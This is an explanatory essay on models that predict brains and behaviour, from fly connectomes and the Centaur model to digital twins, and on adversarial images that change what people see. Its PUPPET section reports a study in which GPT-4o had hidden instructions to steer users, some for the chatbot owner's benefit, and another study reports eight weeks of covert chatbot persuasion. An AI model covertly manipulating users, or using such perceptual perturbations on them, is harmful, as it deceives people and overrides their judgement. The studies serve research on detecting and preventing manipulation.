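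The worm's neurons also communicate outside the mapped connections. They release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on distant cells for seconds to hours. Biologists have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor it activates. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes other than those predicted from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

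Recordings of the whole nervous system would help, but a crawling worm bends and stretches, which makes its neurons hard to track. One of the larger datasets covers about 150 neurons in the heads of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes each, at fewer than two images per second. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict upcoming neural activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from the rate at which more data reduced the errors, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

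The most detailed recent model, BAAIWorm (2024), connects 136 simulated neurons to a body with 96 muscles and feeds the body's movements back to the neurons. It reproduces one of the worm's many behaviours, zigzagging towards food. It is also unclear which worm to model, because the 1986 map combined parts of several animals, and 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

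### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but its models have become more impressive. The FlyWire project mapped the brain of an adult female, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, using artificial intelligence to trace the cells and 33 person-years of human proofreading. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a working model with very few additions. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge back towards a resting level, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. All the neurons have the same electrical properties. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is

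w_ij = W × s_j × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, s_j is +1 if j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is one constant for the entire brain.

Shiu and colleagues had to fit only one number, W. They adjusted it until activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then used the model to predict which neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, and what would happen if they silenced or activated particular cells. Of the 164 predictions that they could compare with experiments, 91% were correct.

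That is strong evidence that wiring determines much of how a fly starts to feed and how it grooms its antennae. But both behaviours use fairly direct routes from a sense organ to a movement, and biologists already understood them well. The model's neurons don't fire until something stimulates them. It has no gap junctions, cannot learn, and treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as if they just excited the neurons they connect to. A real fly's behaviour changes with hunger, mating and isolation, but the model has no variable for hunger, so it gives a starved fly and a full one the same response to sugar, much as the fundraising model gave the same prediction for urgent and non-urgent messages.

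In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete brain emulation to a simulated body. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. The team combined Shiu's brain model with an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches and tastes into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain, reads a few of its output neurons, and moves the body.

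Much of what looks lifelike in the video comes from the last step. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon's program reads only a handful, including two for steering and one for forward speed, and the team chose by hand how strongly each affects the movement. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon Systems calls the visual input "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does, and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The team warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

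In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore hardly evidence that a model has the right brain. A better test would be to change something inside the model, such as silencing a neuron, and check whether the same change has the same effect in the real animal. Shiu and colleagues did this for feeding and grooming.

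In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented a better map, which covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* gives its size as over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Unlike FlyWire, the map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Modellers can therefore follow a command from the brain most of the way to the muscles, a route Eon had to guess.

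The map predicts nothing until someone adds a model of the neurons. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what the map leaves out, including how much current each synapse passes, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of each cell. Within days of the release, people posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. One showed it playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, but the video's maker admitted that the system had been overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

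Even a perfect model of this male would not be a complete model of any other fly. Genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as whether they tend to turn left or right. People presumably differ far more, so a complete model of one person would need measurements of that person's brain.

### The mouse and the human

Mapping connectomes has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. A shorter summary of the project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030. It assumes a budget of $1 billion for a mouse connectome, or about $14 for each of 70 million neurons, and $100 billion for a human one, or about $1.16 for each of 86 billion neurons. At the zebrafish price, the human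 map would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more tangled than a fish larva's, so they are harder to trace.

Imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of the most advanced electron microscopes, and imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000. The images of the human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least two billion one-terabyte drives. So far the largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the initial release included only 104 that people had fully checked.

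All this work would produce a map of the wiring. To find out what the neurons do, researchers also have to record their activity in a living brain, and size is a much greater obstacle to recording than to mapping. Most of the following figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Large recordings of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | About 150 neurons, 1.7 images a second |
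| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Brain imaged, checking under way | About 70,000 neurons, 1 image a second |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete | Upper third of the brain, 8–12 images a second |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Up to 1 million neurons, 2 images a second |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than 0.0001% of the brain | About 100 neurons from one probe, during surgery |

Neurons can fire many times between two such images. Light also scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. In people, the most precise methods require surgery, and many of those that work in animals require genetic engineering. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

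Their alternative is to infer what neurons do from their structure. Researchers would map the brains of small animals and record neural activity in the same animals, learn rules for how a cell's shape, connections and molecules determine its behaviour, and apply those rules to a map of a human brain. The plan depends on rules from flies and fish also holding in people, and nobody can fully check that without the recordings the plan is meant to replace. It also can't provide a model of a living person, because mapping at this resolution means slicing up a dead brain, so even much cheaper microscopes would not let a chatbot company obtain its users' connectomes this way.

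Computing power is a smaller obstacle than data. Lu and colleagues have already run a network of 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a person has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had no human connectome, so they set the connections using brain scans that average over blocks of tissue three millimetres across, and the model is therefore not a copy of anyone's brain. Its predictions of how people would rate emotional pictures had a correlation of 0.655 with the real ratings, accounting for about 43% of the variation.

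Some groups are skipping single neurons. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported on a project that will collect brain data for five years and train a model on it. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch, listen to, remember and describe natural scenes. Researchers record their brains first with a powerful MRI scanner, which shows where activity occurs, and then with magnetic-field sensors, which show when it occurs.

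Even the best MRI scanners combine the activity of hundreds or thousands of neurons in each measurement. They detect changes in blood oxygen that take about ten seconds to rise and fall, long enough for someone to hear more than twenty words. The magnetic recordings are faster but locate activity less precisely. So the Stanford model will be a simulation by the standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, though it will draw on much more information than a diary contains. It may predict average responses to ordinary scenes very well. But if two messages affect different neurons within the same small block of tissue, the scans may look alike even when the person's responses differ.

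The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Neuralink and others are also building or have released large models of human or mouse brains. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains it. For preventing manipulation, the model's worst-case accuracy matters more than whether it explains brain activity.

### Nobody knows which details matter

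Which biological details a faithful emulation needs is a central, unresolved question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The candidates include gap junctions, particular proteins, neuromodulators and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). The team proposes studying small animals, measuring as much as possible and testing which details a model can leave out. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade and cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars each.

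Matching recorded activity does not prove that an emulation is complete, because models with different internal settings can produce the same activity. Suppose two emulations match every recording of a person, but only one includes the effects of stress hormones. If all the recordings come from calm days, we cannot tell from them which emulation is better, even though the two may behave differently during a crisis.

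This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that disturb the brain in controlled ways as well as tests of ordinary activity. In a fly, researchers can silence one type of neuron after another. In people, they can stimulate regions of the brain, but they cannot switch chosen neurons on and off. So even if someone built a complete model of a person, researchers might be unable to confirm that it was complete.

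An accurate emulation of a person might also have moral status. If consciousness depends on how a brain's parts interact, and not on what they are made of, a good enough copy could have experiences and suffer. Philosophers who think consciousness requires living tissue would disagree. Mineault says today's virtual flies are not conscious, but it would be much harder to judge whether a faithful copy of a human brain was. If developers used such a copy to test whether millions of messages were manipulative, they might be manipulating someone each time a message worked.

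## Models that predict what people choose and believe

Psychologists can model people by recording what many people choose and fitting a program to the records, without measuring brains. The most ambitious program of this kind so far is a language model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, say that it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in words. If that were true without exception, Centaur would count as a complete model for a large class of inputs.

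### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

The team transcribed 160 published experiments into plain text by hand. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on each trial and which key the person pressed. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, or about 178 each. Many of the experiments are "bandit" games, in which a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Others test memory, planning or the ability to sort things into categories.

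Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a huge amount of ordinary text. They kept its parameters fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters only to raise the probability that the model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

To measure the fit, they looked up the probability that the model had given to each key a person really pressed, and averaged the negative logarithms:

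score = −(1/N) Σ ln M(rᵢ | xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th choice and xᵢ is everything in the transcript before it. Lower scores are better. A score of s means the model typically gave the chosen option a probability of e^(−s), so a model that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
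| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Centaur typically gave the chosen option a probability of 0.64, against 0.57 for the specialised models, and it beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur because, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, the specialised models were fitted with one set of parameters for everyone, whereas psychologists normally fit them to each person separately.

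The other rows test Centaur on experiments outside its training data. In the second row, the story of a game changed from spaceships and alien planets to magic carpets and genies, but the rules stayed the same. In the third, people chose among three slot machines. Psych-101 contains games with two machines and games with more than three, so this is a fairly small change. The specialised model did badly there, but its parameters had been fitted to a game with two machines. The last row is the biggest change because it tests logical reasoning, which Psych-101 doesn't contain at all. Centaur still did better than plain Llama on it.

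These are strong results for average-case accuracy, but an average can hide a few very bad predictions. Suppose a model gives one choice in every thousand a probability of one in a million. Those choices add only 0.014 to its score, a tenth of the gap between Centaur and Llama in the first row. An optimizer set to find surprising behaviour would search for those cases.

### When the model plays by itself

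The scores in the table all come from predicting one step at a time. If Centaur guesses wrong, the transcript still records what the person did, and the next guess is based on that record. A developer who wants to predict where a conversation will lead has no record of the later steps and must feed the model its own guesses instead.

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still fail to reproduce their behaviour over many choices. Suppose a person choosing between two slot machines plays one for 54 rounds, notices that the other now pays better, and plays that one for the remaining 46. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but it would never switch machines if it played by itself.

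Namazova and colleagues looked for this problem in Centaur with a game in which one machine pays out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% of the time afterwards. Centaur predicted a sequence of choices in this game better than Llama did. Those choices came from a standard formula for learning from rewards, so they represent human behavior only as well as the formula does. When Centaur made its own choices, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never left the first machine, while Llama switched more convincingly.

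Namazova and colleagues used human data in their other two tests. In the "horizon task", people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because what they learn will be useful for longer. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show this effect when it played the task itself. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and reported success, with an average reward of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, and a similar amount of exploration. They compared a fitted exploration parameter and total rewards, which can be similar even when two players play differently. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often the player picked the better machine at each point in the game.

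The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's fine-tuning data. The player has to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and notice when it changes. Centaur made far more errors than people, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

Even a small chance of error in each reply adds up over a conversation. If each simulated reply has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, ten replies in a row will all be right only about 60% of the time.

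### Long lists and ignored instructions

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of a human mind, so simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. One of their tests was digit span, in which a person sees a list of digits and repeats it. Most people manage about seven digits. Peters (2025) says in *Large-scale models*, a university lecture on the debate, that Centaur matched human responses well on lists of the usual length but could also repeat lists of up to 64 items perfectly. When it failed, it lost the entire list, which people rarely do. O'Grady (2025) puts the figure at up to 256 digits in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story for *Science*, and adds that the critics got Centaur to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test.

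Centaur probably reproduces the digits by copying them from the list, which stays in the text it reads. Data from short lists can't reveal this problem, because a model with limited memory and a model that copies perfectly but imitates typical human mistakes would fit the data equally well. Their predictions would differ only on lists longer than anyone tested.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur pays attention to the task at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered the text in three ways:

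- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They deleted everything except the keys that the person had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text said.

Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when only the key presses were left. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices, and does not truly understand instructions. However, it predicted choices best with the original text, so the instructions and trial descriptions made some difference.

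The test with the order to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems. Liu and Ding left the original participants' choices in the text, so Centaur's input described someone who had apparently received this order and then pressed other keys. Anyone predicting that person's next choice should expect them to keep ignoring the order. A fairer test would give the order to new volunteers and compare Centaur's predictions with their choices.

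The result with only the key presses is harder to explain away, and another experiment supports it. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu separated the task description from the person's earlier choices. Centaur beat specialised models even with no task description, but did worse than them on some tasks when the earlier choices were removed. Much of its advantage therefore comes from following a person's habits, which a chatbot couldn't do in its first message to a new user.

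Centaur's extra training may also matter less than it appears. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the spaceship game's structure but no training on people's choices. Some fitted the human data about as well as Centaur.

Binz and colleagues have answered only part of this criticism. When critics objected that prediction is not explanation, Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". Whalen's *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior* reports that he also said other researchers need to validate the model. For *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's results and had received no response when it published. The article also quoted Chris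 Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought four tasks were too few to refute the research programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

The team has since built a new dataset, Psych-201, and used it to compare many language models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that post-training, which turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes the model worse at matching human behaviour. The gap between raw and post-trained models is wider in newer models, although the raw models keep improving. Developers who ask their latest chatbot to imitate a user are therefore likely to get a less accurate result than the raw model could give.

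### How complete is a theory, on the economists' measure?

A score of 0.44 is hard to judge by itself because people's behavior is partly unpredictable from the information given. Fudenberg and colleagues' completeness score accounts for this by comparing a theory's improvement over a naive rule with the largest improvement possible using the same features. *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines the errors in the score as averages over one distribution of inputs and outcomes.

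A theory can score 100% on completeness and still predict badly. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of stock prices, where past prices are only a small part of the information that matters. Suppose that guessing "50%" every day for whether a share will rise gives a squared error of 0.250, and that the best rule based on past prices lowers this to 0.249. A theory that also reaches 0.249 is 100% complete, although it has removed only 0.4% of the error. Its score would be the same whether the remaining error was due to chance or to news that the feature list leaves out.

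The distribution of inputs matters as much as the features. Take the earlier case in which the fundraising model ignored urgency and only one in a hundred of the friend's requests for money was urgent. Suppose the four combinations of sender and request are equally common, urgency is on the feature list, and error means squared error. The naive rule always predicts the overall average, 0.202.

| Messages | Naive rule's excess error | Model's excess error | Completeness |
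|---|---|---|---|
| The usual mixture | 0.0162 | 0.0016 | 90% |
| Only urgent requests for money from the friend | 0.487 | 0.627 | −29% |

Excess error means error beyond that of the best possible rule. On the usual mixture, the model looks very good. Once an optimizer finds the urgent request and sends only that, the model does worse than the naive rule. A completeness score depends on both the theory and the distribution of inputs, and an optimizer changes that distribution.

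A high score also means little if the theory could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) therefore propose measuring a theory's "restrictiveness" as well, by checking how closely it can approximate arbitrary made-up behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur, like people, predicted artificial players of economic games less accurately (35%) than human ones (64%), but they tested a Centaur already trained on human data. Measuring restrictiveness would require training the same system on made-up behaviour and seeing how well it fits.

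The usual completeness score evaluates a theory at the parameter values that best fit the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) defines a "probabilistic completeness" that instead scores a theory across all the parameter values it allows, weighted by the probability the theory assigns to each. A theory therefore scores lower if it allows many values that fit badly.

In psychology, Popov (2023) uses "completeness" more strictly. Under his "Principle of Completeness", a theory of memory will convince people only when it makes precise predictions for individuals in any new memory task, without being refitted except to a separate standard set of tests. This is close to requiring a complete model of one part of the mind, and Centaur's performance on long lists falls well short of it.

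### Digital twins

Psych-101 has little information about its participants, and Binz and colleagues want future versions to include details such as age and personality. Researchers who build "digital twins" start with such details. They give a language model a long record of one person's answers, or an interview with them, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build a model, or twin, of each person. The twins matched the participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This score is relative to the participants' consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, a twin scores 85% by predicting 68% of all answers correctly.

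A digital twin can get many answers right without capturing much about the individual. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a twin that always says yes will be right 70% of the time, but it can't identify who will say no. Correlation across people is a better test of whether twins capture individual differences, and the results on that test are much weaker. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. Twins whose answers cluster around the typical one will tend to miss unusual people, some of whom may be the easiest to manipulate.

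### Predicting a change of mind

Manipulation usually means changing what someone believes or does, so a model meant to prevent it has to predict those changes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can predict such changes. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Each person rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. In some conditions, GPT-4o had hidden instructions to steer the person, either for the person's benefit or for that of the chatbot's owner. The project and its dataset are called PUPPET.

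Four language models then read each conversation, along with the statement and the first rating, and predicted the second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, which is clearly better than chance, but the errors were large. Always predicting the average change would give a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. GPT-4o, the best of the four, had an error of 20.0, and the others had errors of 21.3 to 21.9.

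GPT-4o reduces squared error by about 18% compared with the naive prediction. A completeness score would divide this reduction by the largest one possible, which nobody knows. If most of the remaining variation is chance, such as people placing the slider slightly differently each time, GPT-4o may already be close to the limit. If it depends on unrecorded facts about each person, there may be a lot left to learn and exploit.

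Shen and colleagues found that adding each person's demographics and personality scores did little to improve the predictions. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, while DeepSeek-V3.1's rose from 0.384 to 0.424. Predictions were best when the chatbot used the person's profile to pursue a harmful aim, with a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o, and worst when it used the profile for a benign aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that blatant persuasion is easier to detect than subtle persuasion, which would make these predictions least reliable for the influence that people are least likely to notice.

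The task was also easier than the one a chatbot would face if it checked a message before sending it. The language models read the whole conversation, including all the person's replies, while the chatbot would have to predict the message's effect without seeing the reply.

Detecting manipulative language is not a reliable way to predict how people's beliefs will change. Shen and colleagues applied nine scores from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion, and only one, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved (0.137). Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their effect.

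### Small averages and individual people

In the PUPPET conversations, the median change in belief was close to zero, yet people's beliefs moved by an average of nearly 16 points in one direction or the other. Some of that movement is noise from the slider, but a median near zero is still weak evidence about how any one person's belief changed.

The same caution applies to reassuring results from larger experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

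This is good evidence that covert persuasion of this kind does not shift a whole population very far. But an average effect of one point could mean that everyone moved one point, that one person in twenty moved twenty points and nobody else moved, or that half moved up eleven points and half moved down nine. The experiment can't fully separate these cases, because each person either talks to the covert chatbot or doesn't, and nobody can observe what the same person would have believed otherwise. In terms of the model, researchers see one draw from H(r | x) for one input x, but the effect on that person depends on H for two inputs.

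Researchers can test whether the average effect differs between groups, such as older and younger users, but only for characteristics they have recorded and groups large enough to measure. If one person in 5,000 were extremely vulnerable to some message, a chatbot with a billion users would have about 200,000 such users, but a random sample of 3,160 people would have about a 53% chance of including none.

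## Images that change what people see

An experiment can miss a weakness because it samples too few people or because it tries the wrong inputs. Vision research has an example of the second problem. Until 2023, researchers generally presumed that a small change to a photograph could not change what people saw in it. They had tried changes designed with standard image-recognition programs, and people had hardly reacted. Then a team designed changes with a program that better matches the primate visual system, and most people no longer named the object in the photograph.

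### Adversarial perturbations and pixel budgets

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixels and assigns a probability to each category on a list. Making one pixel slightly redder changes these probabilities a little, and anyone who has the network can work out every pixel's effect in one calculation. An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes chosen using this calculation to make the network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a well-known example in which a network labels a panda as a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

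A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, the size of the whole perturbation is

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀₅₂₈²)

The pixel budget is the size of the largest change to an image that the experimenter allows. Turning a black picture white would take about 388, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. A budget of 30, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by 0.077, or about 20 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

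### Why people seemed stable

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations also work on people. Nobody can calculate how each pixel affects a person's brain, so the researchers designed perturbations to mislead ten networks at once, hoping to mislead people too. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 steps. Their 38 volunteers saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was added upside down, so noise alone did not explain the result. But people with unlimited time generally still recognised the original object.

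Later experiments with standard networks also found small effects. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a cat-or-dog test without a time limit, in which people's error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with a flipped version of it. In another test, people saw two altered copies of one picture, such as an omelette, and chose which looked more like a cat. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 steps, they chose the copy that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to design the perturbation chose that copy 85.3% of the time.

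Researchers disagreed about whether people and networks responded to the same things. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a network would give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) found that agreement between people and networks fell nearly to chance after controlling for details such as the selection of images and the answer choices.

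Elsayed and colleagues had suggested two explanations for why people with unlimited time resisted the perturbations. People might be fundamentally more robust than the networks, or they might be highly vulnerable to other perturbations that could not be found using those networks, which work too differently from a brain. Five years later, the prevailing assumption was still that people were more robust.

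### A better guide

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the other explanation. They used four versions of one network design, ResNet50, to guide their image perturbations. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training, which teaches a network to label pictures correctly even when they have been perturbed to mislead it. The perturbation budgets during training were 1, 3 and 10. Earlier studies had found that the internal activity of adversarially trained networks matches recordings from primate visual areas more closely than that of standard networks.

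For a picture x of category y, the program looked for

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the guide network, ε is the pixel budget, and L is large when the network gives y a low probability. The program repeatedly took a small step in the direction that raised L fastest, and scaled the perturbation back whenever it exceeded the budget. To steer people towards a chosen category, it put that category in place of y and minimised L instead. It used no data about people's responses.

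Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the person then chose one of nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect. When the guide was trained at a budget of 3 and the perturbations had a pixel budget of 30, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original category. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

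Random changes of the same size raised people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Geometry helps explain why. A random perturbation of size 30 is spread over 150,528 dimensions, so it typically moves the picture only about 0.08 along any one direction. If people are sensitive to only a few directions, random testing will hardly ever push far along them.

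The difference from the earlier experiments came from which numbers changed and in which direction. The size of the changes doesn't explain it, because a budget of 30 allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 steps per number, while Elsayed and colleagues allowed up to 32.

People were still less sensitive than the networks. For a fair comparison, Gaziv and colleagues tested the pictures on a second network, trained in the same way as the guide but from a different starting point. People typically needed about twice the perturbation to be disrupted as often as this network. For a given pixel budget, pictures made with the guide adversarially trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people less than those made with the guide trained at 3.

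### Did people make a mistake?

The changes at a budget of 30 are visible and may add real features of the new category. If a photograph of a dog contains something like a beak and feathers, a person who answers "bird" may be describing the picture correctly.

Elsayed and colleagues had raised the same worry about their own pictures, and warned that anyone hoping to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard of truth than human labels. They could answer that people with enough time still gave their pictures the original label. That answer is less convincing for the 2023 pictures. When the 2023 team showed some of theirs, made with a budget of 20, for up to 800 milliseconds, the pictures disrupted people's perception about as often as they did at 200 milliseconds. One would expect this if the pictures had really come to look like something else.

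A budget of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, which is 130. When Gaziv and colleagues blended each picture with a real photograph from the target category, within the same budget, people did not choose that category more often. So the program's changes were more effective than adding a faint copy of another animal.

But distance in pixels is a poor measure of how much the content has changed. A budget of 30 is enough to change every number by 0.5 in a 35-by-35-pixel patch, or by 0.2 in an 87-by-87-pixel patch, about 15% of the picture. Someone could draw a small face in the first patch or a pale one in the second. The comparison with 130 therefore doesn't rule out that the perturbation added part of a bird.

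The objection is probably right about many of the pictures. The old presumption still fails, because it held that changes this small would not alter people's reports, whether or not the new reports were mistaken. But the objection matters for manipulation, because getting a new answer by showing people a different object need not bypass their judgement. Veerabadran and colleagues largely avoid the objection, since an omelette altered by 2 steps is plainly still an omelette. However, their effect was only two points above chance, and the large effects come from pictures that may have acquired a new object.

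### What a failed attack is worth

A successful perturbation proves that a weakness exists, even if the guide was poor, but a failed one shows only that this particular change did not work. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that people have some weakness, and we try a guide that would find it 5% of the time if it existed. A failure would lower that probability only to 49%. With a guide that would find it 90% of the time, a failure would lower it to 9%. The standard networks were poor guides, like the fundraising model that left out urgency.

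A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show how well it can guide a search for weaknesses. For *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), Prince, Wang and colleagues recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps with object recognition, in two macaques. A standard network and an adversarially trained one predicted the responses to natural photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to alter photographs in small steps meant to gradually raise or lower the activity at a recording site. The correlation between intended and actual activity was 0.855 in the first monkey and 0.711 in the second for the adversarially trained network, compared with 0.470 and 0.308 for the standard one.

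*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) reports a similar weakness in models that predict human brain scans. It compares models built on 14 standard networks, which predicted activity about equally well in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. Changes to an image too small for people to notice could push a model's prediction far outside the normal range. Changes designed using one standard network often failed to affect models built on another. Those designed using adversarially trained networks transferred better and altered the pictures in recognisable ways.

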